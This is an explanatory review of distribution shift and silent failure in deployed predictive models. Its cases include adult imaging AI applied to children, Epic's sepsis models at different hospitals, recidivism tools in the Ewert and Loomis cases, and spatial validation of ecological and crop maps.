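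Salman and colleagues, also in the review, give a rough idea of how much nodule size matters. They tested a commercial detector on 30 patients aged 12 to 18. On scans with 1 mm slices, its sensitivity was 39% for all nodules and 68% when they excluded nodules smaller than the software was designed to find. Published figures for adults range from 68% to 100%, so size may account for much of the gap with adults but probably not all of it. With 3 mm slices, the sensitivities were 26% and 49%. Doctors can't exclude small nodules in patients like Hardie and colleagues', who had known or suspected cancer, because a small nodule may be a sign that the cancer has spread.

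Some diseases also look different in children. Agarwal and colleagues give tuberculosis as an example and warn against assuming that their results extend to it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* reports that one adult-trained tuberculosis detector had a sensitivity as low as 19% on children's chest X-rays. That is the worst figure for one system, but at that sensitivity a clinic screening children with it would miss about four in five of those with tuberculosis.

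### One adult X-ray product in two hospitals

Two of the most informative tests used the same product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which scores a chest X-ray for findings such as pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus). Shin and colleagues ran it on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 0 to 18 at a South Korean hospital. Agarwal and colleagues ran a later version on X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Freiburg, Germany. Both studies used the adult threshold score of 15.

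| Test | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, all ages and findings | 67.2 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Shin and colleagues, over age 2, without cardiomegaly | 86.4 | 97.9 | 96.9 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, ages 2 to 14 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, ages 2 to 6 | 88.1 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, ages 7 to 14 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 89.7 |

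Accuracy overstates how well the software performed in the Korean test. About 85% of the X-rays had no finding, so a program that never flagged anything would have been 84.7% accurate, only slightly below the product's 87.5%.

Age made a large difference in both hospitals. In Korea, children aged 2 or under accounted for 81.5% of the errors after the researchers excluded cardiomegaly. That works out to errors on about 25% of X-rays in this age group, compared with about 3% in older patients. In a four-month-old girl, the software marked a normal thymus as consolidation and a nodule, with a score of 88.

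Accuracy also varied by finding. The Korean software caught 98.5% of pneumothoraces, and 89% of its pneumothorax flags were correct. It caught only 64% of consolidations. It caught 18 of 20 cases of cardiomegaly, but only 12% of its cardiomegaly flags were correct. In Freiburg, 42% of cardiomegaly flags were correct, even though the software wrongly flagged a slightly larger share of the children without cardiomegaly. Cardiomegaly was over eight times as common among the Freiburg children, which is enough to explain the higher share of correct flags.

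The two studies' results differ most on specificity in older children. Even without heart and mediastinal findings (the mediastinum is the space between the lungs), specificity was 84.8% in Freiburg, compared with 97.9% in Korea. The studies covered different age ranges and hospitals, and they also established the correct answers differently. The Korean radiologist saw the software's output and accepted or rejected it, which probably made the reference answers agree more with the software. The Freiburg radiologist read the X-rays in a separate session. The Freiburg figures are therefore the better guide to what a new hospital should expect. The claim that the product matches its adult accuracy of 97% to 99% in older children is based on the Korean study's more lenient test.

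### Resetting the threshold for children

A hospital can't retrain a commercial model, but it may be able to change the operating threshold. *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the same product at the same Korean hospital. The study used 4,727 X-rays to find the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity for each finding. This was 15 for nodules, as in adults, but 14 for consolidation, 11 for pneumothorax and 6 for fluid around the lungs. For pneumothorax at age 2 or under, it was 3, which caught every case, while the adult threshold had caught half.

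They then tried the new thresholds on 2,630 X-rays from the following three months. Pneumothorax sensitivity at age 2 or under rose from 40% to 60%, well short of the 100% in the first set. The published rates imply that the later set held only five X-rays showing a pneumothorax in this age group, so the new thresholds caught just one more. Specificity fell from 99.7% to 96.9%, which means false alarms rose from roughly 4 to roughly 40. That could be a good trade for a dangerous condition in a baby, but one extra case is very weak evidence that it is.

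Agarwal and colleagues found that the threshold should move the other way. Their best value was 44.5, which raised specificity from 82.3% to 92.4% and lowered sensitivity from 87.5% to 80.0%. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Shin, Han and colleagues set a threshold for each finding separately, while Agarwal's team set one for all findings together. When all findings share a threshold, a healthy child has several chances to be flagged, which favours a higher threshold. Agarwal's team also chose and tested their threshold on the same 958 X-rays, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Another hospital could not safely copy either study's thresholds.

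A new threshold helps only if the model still scores sick children above healthy ones. It did so for pneumothorax in children aged 2 or under, with an AUROC of 0.98 in the first set and 0.96 in the second. Cardiomegaly is harder to fix with a new threshold. If a healthy newborn scores higher than a ten-year-old with an enlarged heart, no single threshold can classify both correctly, and the hospital would need a separate one for each age group.

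### The case for supervised reuse

Agarwal and colleagues argue that adult tools could support doctors who treat children until dedicated products exist. In *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*, Sammer (2022) found that only six of the 193 radiology tools cleared by the US regulator were for children. All six processed or measured images, and none detected or diagnosed disease. A paediatric label also does not mean that a tool was validated on children. Laborie and colleagues cite a study of 149 AI devices labelled for children in 2024. Only 28 had validation data that included children, 22 had been validated on adults alone, and there was no information on the remaining 99.

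The realistic alternative to an adult tool is often no tool, and the Freiburg results for ages 7 to 14 are good enough to be useful to a radiologist. One ten-year-old had Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, in the first rib. The software marked the right place with a score of 73 but labelled it consolidation, fibrosis and nodule. The label had to be wrong because the software has no category for Ewing sarcoma. A radiologist who examines the marked area can supply the right label, but a doctor who trusts the software's label might treat the child for an infection.

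Supervision has to cover the unflagged images as well, since 25 of the 649 X-rays that the software left unflagged in Freiburg had a relevant finding. It also takes someone who knows what is normal at each age, and such people are not where most children are. According to Sammer (2022), in *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology*, children's hospitals perform only just over a quarter of children's CT scans. For infants the case is weak even with a specialist present, given the Korean error rate. The Freiburg team left out children under 2 because their anatomy and diseases differ so much. (One member of the team works for Lunit. The paper states that the company had no part in the study's design or analysis.)

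### Triage tools and the children in the queue

Software built for adults can put children at risk even when nobody runs it on them. A triage tool checks incoming scans for urgent findings, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves the flagged scans to the top of the radiologist's list. In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned publicly that such tools, built for adults, were a safety risk to children. If a hospital runs the tool only on adults, an adult with a bleed moves ahead of a child with the same bleed, and the child waits longer even though the model has made no error.

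Staff can also misread a missing flag. Sammer, who chaired the College's workgroup on AI for children, describes reports of at least a couple of cases in which the software had never run on a child's scan, but people took the lack of a flag to mean that it had found nothing.

How often this delays care is unknown. Laborie and colleagues say the College warned about tools that push important findings in children down the queue, which could suggest that it had documented delays. But Sammer wrote later in 2022 that the effect on children was not yet known, and the review's search, which ran to June 2025, found no original study of triage tools in children. The mechanism is still simple enough to take seriously, and a hospital can check for it by comparing waiting times for children's scans before and after it introduces the tool.

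One remedy is to use the tool on children too, if it works on them. *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that Cavallo, Sammer and colleagues tested an adult tool for detecting brain bleeds on 1,996 head CT scans of patients aged 6 to 17. Sensitivity was 94.2% and specificity 94.7%. This is one of the better results for adult software in children, perhaps because a bleed looks much the same in a ten-year-old as in an adult. The positive predictive value was 62.5%, so three in eight flagged scans had no bleed, which is tolerable when a flag only changes the order in which scans are read. But the study excluded children under 6. If a hospital extends the tool only to the ages tested, the youngest patients will be the only ones without it, and Sammer asks what happens to those who are still not triaged.

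### Skin lesions on darker skin

Adults can also belong to a group mostly missing from the training data. Many collections of skin-lesion photographs show mostly light skin. Melanoma is the same disease on any skin, so this is mainly covariate shift, but redness and pigment look different against darker skin. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested existing models on 656 photographs of lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, chosen to include a range of skin tones. The models did worse on dark skin than on light skin.

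Dermatologists judging the same photographs also did worse on dark skin. They supply many of the labels from which such models learn, so their errors can pass into the models. Labels based on biopsy results avoid that problem. When Daneshjou and colleagues trained the models further on their own photographs, the performance gap between light and dark skin closed. Those photographs all came from one university's clinics, however, so it is unclear whether the gap would stay closed elsewhere.

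## Risk scores moved to new hospitals and prison populations

A threshold chosen for adults' X-rays may not suit children's, and risk scores can have the same problem when they move between hospitals or prison populations. A risk score turns facts about a person, such as temperature and blood pressure or age and past convictions, into a number. Staff either compare the number with a threshold or read it as a probability, often using a table of what happened to earlier people with the same score. The threshold and the table both come from the place where the score was developed, and either can be wrong for a new place even if the score ranks people there just as well.

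Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.85 at two hospitals. Several differences between them could still make it misleading at the second.

- Recording habits: if the second hospital runs fewer blood tests, every patient's score might come out ten points lower. The order of the patients stays the same, but fewer of the sick ones reach the threshold.
- Base rates (label shift): if the illness is half as common, the threshold catches the same share of sick patients, but more of its alarms are false.
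- Outcome definitions (a form of concept shift): if the second hospital also counts milder cases as the illness, more of the people with any given score will have it, and the stated probabilities will be too low.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. It accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), and its early symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model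 is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The first independent validation, which University of Michigan researchers published in 2021, found 0.63. It covered 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

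Part of that drop in AUROC came from differences in how the two evaluations were done, rather than from the move to a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. His team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise.

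The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection. In the 2024 article, the University of Michigan researchers say they suspect that some of the inputs encode clinicians' suspicions. Such a score rises when doctors are already worried and may stay low when they have missed something, which is when an alert would help most. In the 2021 study, only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%) both triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. The score would also change with local habits, because doctors in one hospital may order antibiotics earlier or more freely than doctors in another.

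Later tests found large differences between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs for nine hospitals in one network. They range from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72, which is still below the range Epic reported. The pooled AUROC, which also includes two Michigan studies, is 0.65.

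The Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Its AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and reached 0.72 in two hospitals where the rate was below 5%. A higher sepsis rate does not lower AUROC by itself, so the more likely cause is the mix of patients. Someone having cancer treatment can have a fever and abnormal blood counts without sepsis, and so is much harder to tell apart from a septic patient than someone with a broken wrist is.

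### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

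Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
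| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Scores per patient (median) | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 0.07 to 0.14.

The thresholds are the clearest evidence against copying settings between hospitals. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and nothing on the screen would show the difference. Emory would get more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Tuning did not remove these differences between sites and may have caused some of them, since it gave each site a slightly different model. Because every site had tuned its model, the study can't show how the untuned version would have performed.

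Base rates affect PPV through a formula that follows from Bayes's rule:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of all patients who have sepsis and get flagged. The bottom line adds those who get flagged without having it. With Michigan's figures,

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 ≈ 0.13

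If only the prevalence changes, to MetroHealth's 1.8%,

PPV = (0.60 × 0.018) / (0.60 × 0.018 + 0.17 × 0.982) = 0.0108 / 0.1777 ≈ 0.06

So about one flagged patient in eight has sepsis in the first case and one in sixteen in the second.

MetroHealth's actual PPV was 0.20, not 0.06. Only 4% of its patients without sepsis scored above the threshold, compared with 17% at Michigan, which more than offset the lower prevalence. The formula is correct, but a hospital that uses another hospital's sensitivity and specificity in it can get a result that is wrong by a factor of three.

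MetroHealth's rate of false alarms may have been low partly because most of its patients were in hospital for only a few hours. A typical patient there received 11 scores, compared with 93 at Michigan, so the model had fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

Wong and colleagues also suggest that the model is better at catching sepsis that starts before patients reach hospital than sepsis that develops on a ward, among people who are already ill. The two sites where most cases began in the emergency department had the highest AUROCs, but four sites are too few to confirm the pattern. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support from a single health system in Massachusetts. A locally trained copy of version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 for scores given in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards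 and 0.76 in intensive care. Because the model was the same in all three places, the difference must come from the patients or the way staff monitored them.

Recording habits also matter for version 2. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its scores in the first hour of a visit unless they have the result of a complete blood count, a routine blood test. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can get that result. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within the first hour and without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory, so these patients had no reliable score beforehand. Wong and colleagues left them out. Counting them as missed would lower the 60% sensitivity to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. An alert might not have helped all of them, since some were probably already receiving treatment.

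The study also could not count patients as missed cases if nobody suspected or treated their sepsis, because it defined sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and a culture (a test for infection). If both the doctors and the model miss a patient's sepsis, the model will look correct in the hospital's records.

### What counts as a correct alert

Measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate the model per patient or per prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the untuned version 2 both ways on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

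The per-patient analysis used one score for each stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, it was the highest score of the whole stay. The per-prediction analysis compared the highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight, and repeated this every hour, starting two hours after admission.

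If a patient triggers alerts 5, 30 and 58 hours into her stay and develops sepsis at hour 60, the per-patient analysis counts one success and leaves out the two early alerts. The per-prediction analysis counts one correct alert and two false ones, which is closer to what the nurses experience.

The per-patient analysis is also easier because patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, and so had less time to reach a high score by chance. Many patients without sepsis also had minor problems, which made them easy to rank low. An hourly analysis compares only patients still in hospital at the same point, and most of the easy cases have gone home by the second day.

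At a threshold of 25, there were about 6 false alerts for every correct one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by prediction. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

The 0.62 is low compared with other studies of version 2. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction when looking 12 hours ahead, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an eight-hour window. Both used tuned models, which may explain part of the gap. The method may also explain part of it, because Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate hourly results. A hospital that puts flagged patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay can rely more on the per-patient figure, but one that pages a nurse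 with every alert needs the per-prediction figure.

The definition of sepsis can change the result just as much. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores from 198,494 encounters against three commonly used definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

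The AUROC varied by 0.09 between definitions, even though the patients and scores were identical. That is nearly as much as it varied between Wong and colleagues' four sites. A hospital that tests the model against one definition and then judges its staff by another may mistake the change in definition for a change in the model's performance.

Other sepsis models vary as Epic's does. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) pooled results from studies of many models and got an AUROC of 0.913. But they would expect a comparable model in a new setting to score anywhere from 0.660 to 0.983, so the high average does little to predict performance at the next hospital.

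### Recidivism scores in other jurisdictions

Prisons, parole boards and courts use similar scores to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. Many of these tools add up points for facts such as age, past convictions and drug use, and a table converts the total into an expected rate of reoffending. Building a tool locally is expensive, so agencies often adopt one from elsewhere.

The meaning of "reoffending" varies a great deal between tools. *Accuracy of Recidivism Prediction Scales* (Cohen and Zimmerman, 1995) applied four American scales to four new groups of offenders. One scale was designed to predict rearrest, another self-reported crime, another a new conviction or the loss of parole, and another either rearrest or a missed court date.

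The base rates in the new groups also differed widely. Police rearrested 47% of a group of young people in job programmes and 46% of a group of convicted adults in California. In two groups of serious juvenile offenders, also in California, they rearrested 93% and 92%. Much of the difference probably came from the length of follow-up, which was about two years for the first two groups and eight to eleven for the others. A table of rearrest probabilities based on the job programmes would have been badly wrong for the juvenile offenders, however well the scale ranked people within each group.

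Recording habits affect these tools twice, because criminal records supply both the inputs and the outcomes. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, two people who behave identically can have different records, and therefore different scores. The person in the heavily policed district is also more likely to be caught next time. If that happens, a validation study there would count the person's high score as correct, even if both people had committed the same crimes.

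*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, a review by Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), covers 36 validation studies with 597,665 people in seven countries. In independent studies with more than 500 people, AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Six of these studies tested the same tool, a widely used interview and records checklist called the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. Small studies, and studies by a tool's own developers, tended to report better results.

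Portland State University's *The Contours of Assessment* summarises an analysis of 130,515 adults assessed with the same family of checklists in several countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia. Accuracy varied significantly between jurisdictions, and the researchers concluded that tailoring a tool to local data can improve its predictions. Some of the variation may come from study design rather than location, since researchers choose different outcomes and follow people for different lengths of time. Either way, an agency adopting a tool can't assume that the published AUROC applies to its own population.

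There is much less evidence on whether the tools' predicted probabilities are accurate than on whether they rank people correctly. Only two of the 36 studies in Fazel and colleagues' review reported calibration, and both tested Static-99, a tool for men who have committed sexual offences. In one study, the tool predicted 1.90 times as many reoffenders as the researchers observed. In the other, the ratio was 1.30, though the margin of error included perfect calibration. An overestimate of 90% could keep people in prison who would not have reoffended, and the other 34 studies did not report results that would reveal such an error.

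### Ewert v. Canada

Static-99 was one of five tools at issue in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). The others were a psychopathy checklist, two guides to the risk of violence and a scale for sexual reoffending. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, argued that developers had built and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people, and that no research had confirmed they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The Correctional Service of Canada had used some of the scores in decisions about his security level, temporary absences and parole.

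Canadian law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The court held, seven to two, that the service had broken this duty. The service had known of concerns about the tools since 2000 but had not researched whether they were valid for Indigenous people, although such research was feasible. It had studied some of its other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

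The Supreme Court did not find that the tools were inaccurate. Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that cultural differences probably affected the tools to some degree, but he could not say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate. A lower court had rejected Ewert's claim because he hadn't shown that the tools were likely to give false results. The Supreme Court held that he didn't need to show this, because the legal duty was about what steps the service took and did not depend on proof of errors.

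The court rejected Ewert's claims that the tools violated his constitutional rights, partly because no evidence before the trial judge showed that they overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. The court noted that the tools might just as well underestimate that risk, which would endanger the public.

The two dissenting judges thought the duty covered only factual records, such as a prisoner's age or criminal history, so the service had to record test scores correctly but did not have to prove that the tests worked. The majority answered that prison staff use the scores as information about a person, so the duty applies to the scores too. The majority's reading seems more sensible for a risk score, since a correctly recorded score is useless if it predicts nothing.

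If a high score leads a parole board to keep someone in prison, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended if released. When a score is too low, a new crime after release may reveal the error.

The court said that if the service wanted to keep using the tools, it had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous offenders. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used the tools or stop using them. Indigenous Watchdog reproduces a recommendation for 2019–2020 that the service respond publicly to the judgment and have outside experts test all the risk tools it used for Indigenous people.

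The published follow-up is partial. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, presented as a response to the case, concludes that there is now enough evidence to justify using Static-99R, the revised version of Static-99, to assess Indigenous people's risk of sexual reoffending. It does not conclude the same for a related tool, Static-2002R. Similar-looking tools can evidently transfer differently, and only testing them on the population in question could have revealed the difference.

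Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2024) reports that the scale, which helps set a new prisoner's security level, still has predictive validity for Indigenous men. But the scale was not one of the five tools in the case, and predictive validity usually means only that people with higher scores have worse outcomes on average. That would not establish that a given score carries the same risk for Indigenous and non-Indigenous men, as a shared cut-off between security levels assumes. Neither publication's stated conclusion covers the psychopathy checklist or the two violence guides.

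### State v. Loomis

Two years before *Ewert*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar gap in the evidence and chose a weaker remedy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered his scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The tool compared defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study testing it on people in Wisconsin.

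The court allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS scores, as long as the scores did not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. It also required any pre-sentence report containing the scores to carry warnings, including one that no Wisconsin validation study had been completed.

The two courts answered different legal questions, since Ewert could rely on a statutory duty of accuracy while Loomis argued that his sentencing had been unfair. The difference between their remedies still matters for silent failure. A warning can prompt a judge to be careful, but it doesn't show whether a score is too high, too low or about right for a defendant in Wisconsin. She can ignore the score or trust it less, but she can't correct it without a local study. Independent studies of COMPAS were still scarce five years later. Fazel and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2021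 and found only one with more than 500 people.

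## Maps and wildlife models in regions without training data

Researchers who fill in a map with a model apply it to thousands of new places at once, whereas Wisconsin's courts applied COMPAS to one new population. The researchers measure something, such as the weight of a forest or the wealth of a village, at a limited number of places. They train a model to predict it from data available everywhere, usually satellite images and climate records, and then run the model on every square of the map. They make the map because most squares have no measurement, but the missing measurements also mean that nobody can check most of the predictions.

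The places where measurements are taken are rarely spread evenly. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) give the example of a global map of nematodes (soil worms) that includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although the training data had no samples from either.

### Why random test splits flatter a map

Places close together tend to be alike, which geographers call spatial autocorrelation. A square of forest next to one with high biomass probably has high biomass too, along with nearly the same rainfall, altitude and colour in satellite images. If researchers hold back a random tenth of their squares for testing, almost every test square sits beside several training squares. A model can then score well by matching each test square to nearby training squares and repeating their values, which won't work where the nearest measurement is far away.

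Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured the effect on a map of forest biomass, the weight of the trees above ground. They took biomass measurements from logging inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries, and trained a random forest on 28,225 squares, each 1 km across, using 9 satellite variables and 27 environmental ones. They tested it by holding back one group of squares at a time, first with random groups and then with 44 geographic clusters. R² is the share of the variation in the measured values that the predictions account for.

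| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Geographic clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the average | – | 82 |

On the geographic test, 36 variables and a very large forest inventory did barely better than writing the average on every square.

Ploton and colleagues then removed all the training squares within a set distance of each test square. R² was 0.50 with no gap, about 0.15 with a gap of 50 km, and close to zero beyond 100 km. A second model, given only each square's coordinates, did about as well at every distance. The first model was apparently using the satellite and climate variables to infer location. The researchers could predict a square's location from those variables alone, with a typical error of about 25 km. This shortcut works near the measured squares, where location predicts biomass, but not in a forest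 200 km away.

In the distance test, the researchers discarded any test square where a variable fell outside its range in the remaining training data. The predictions were still nearly worthless, so unfamiliar climates don't explain this result.

Spatial tests can also make a map seem less accurate than it is. If the measurements cover an area evenly, most unmeasured squares are close to a measured one, so predicting whole held-back regions is harder than filling in the map. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) accept this objection in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*. They respond by choosing test groups so that the distances between test and training points match those between the map's squares and the training points.

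They tried this on a map of plant species in South America, where the samples were bunched together. R² was 0.71 with random groups and 0.47 with matched ones. Cutting the predictors from 11 to 5 raised the matched score to 0.52 but left the random score at 0.71, so a developer who used random groups would have had no reason to cut them. (The matched test also guided the choice of the five predictors, so the rise to 0.52 may be partly luck.)

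### The area of applicability

Even a fair test gives one average score for the whole map, though some squares may be unlike anything in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma proposed a way to find and mask those squares.

1. Scale each predictor by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, σ. Degrees and millimetres then become comparable.
2. Multiply each scaled predictor by a weight, w, for its importance to the model. In their study this was how much the model's error grew when they shuffled that predictor's values.
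3. Measure the distance from the new square, k, to the nearest training point, i, across all the predictors, j: d(k) = minᵢ √ Σⱼ [wⱼ (xₖⱼ − xᵢⱼ) / σⱼ]²
4. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training points, d̄, to get the dissimilarity index: DI(k) = d(k) / d̄
5. Mask the square if its index exceeds a cut-off.

To set the cut-off, researchers calculate the same index for each training point, based on its distance to the nearest training point in a different test group. The cut-off is the value that 95% of training points fall below. Squares with index values below the cut-off make up the area of applicability, where the model's average error should match its error in testing.

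Suppose a model uses temperature (σ = 4 °C, weight 4) and rainfall (σ = 500 mm, weight 2), and the average distance between training points is 5.5. A mountain square is 3 °C cooler and 1,000 mm wetter than its nearest training point. The weighted differences are 4 × 3/4 = 3 and 2 × 1,000/500 = 4, so the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the index is 5/5.5 = 0.91. A second square is 1 °C cooler and 250 mm wetter than its nearest training point, so its distance is √2 and its index is 0.26. A cut-off of 0.59, the value in one of Meyer and Pebesma's examples, would mask the mountain square and keep the second.

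They chose the 95% rule using 972 simulations on a map of Europe, with an invented quantity whose true value was known everywhere. Inside the area of applicability, the true error matched the test error on average. In the example with the 0.59 cut-off, the quantity ranged from 0 to 1, and the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. Disagreement among the trees of the random forest, a common measure of uncertainty, did not correspond to the true errors.

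The result depends on how the test groups are chosen. When the sample points were in tight clusters, random groups gave a small area with a low error, while geographic groups gave a much larger area with about twice the error. Each error estimate was roughly right for its own area, but it would be a mistake to quote the low error for the large area.

The index checks only inputs, so it cannot detect concept shift, such as when the same climate occurs with different forests on two continents. The simulations could not test this limitation because the simulated quantity depended entirely on climate. Ploton and colleagues' result suggests that concept shift matters in practice, since their model failed on distant squares whose conditions were within the training range. An area of applicability built on their geographic clusters might have included many of those squares, though their predictions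 would at least have come with the larger error.

A single odd training point can also make a whole region look familiar. The CAST software now counts the training points near each square to expose this. A masked square, on the other hand, may have a perfectly good prediction. (Distance-based detectors for images rest on the same idea.)

### Crop maps on other continents

Crop mapping from satellite images relies largely on how fields change over a season. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested a publicly released crop model built on Prithvi-EO-2.0, a foundation model (a large model for many tasks) from NASA and IBM. The crop model's developers had fine-tuned it on about 5,000 American samples to distinguish 13 classes, including corn, soybeans, forest and open water. Kolluru and colleagues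 ran it unchanged on 37 new scenes in 12 countries and compared the output with an existing map of each region.

| Region | Scenes | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| South America | 7 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Distance from the training data alone explains little of the loss, although the paper presents the rows as increasingly distant. Canada did worse than South America on both measures, and Europe had the best macro-F1 outside the United States. Some of the loss may occur because each reference map defines its classes differently. Merging three pairs of classes that the model often confused, such as forest with wetlands, raised accuracy by 19 percentage points in Canada and 2 in the United States. Merging can never lower accuracy, so only the size of the gain is informative.

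Timing made a larger difference. At eight sites, the researchers compared the model's accuracy on images from inside and outside the growing season of the same year. With the out-of-season images, accuracy fell from 76% to 10% at Urbana, Illinois, and from 84% to 36% at Kearney, Nebraska. The model's average confidence at Kearney fell only from 85% to 76%. Both places are in the United States, where the training data came from. A user abroad who copied the American dates could make the same mistake without any sign of it on the map.

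Kolluru and colleagues conclude that much of the decline between continents comes from mistimed images rather than geography. Their experiment shows that mistimed images can cause a decline this large, but it doesn't show that they caused the one in Europe. The two European sites in the experiment scored only 43% and 56% even with well-timed images.

All of these places had a reference map to check against, but many of the countries that most need crop statistics lack one. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) warns that its models may not transfer directly to sub-Saharan Africa, where yields are low and the seasons differ.

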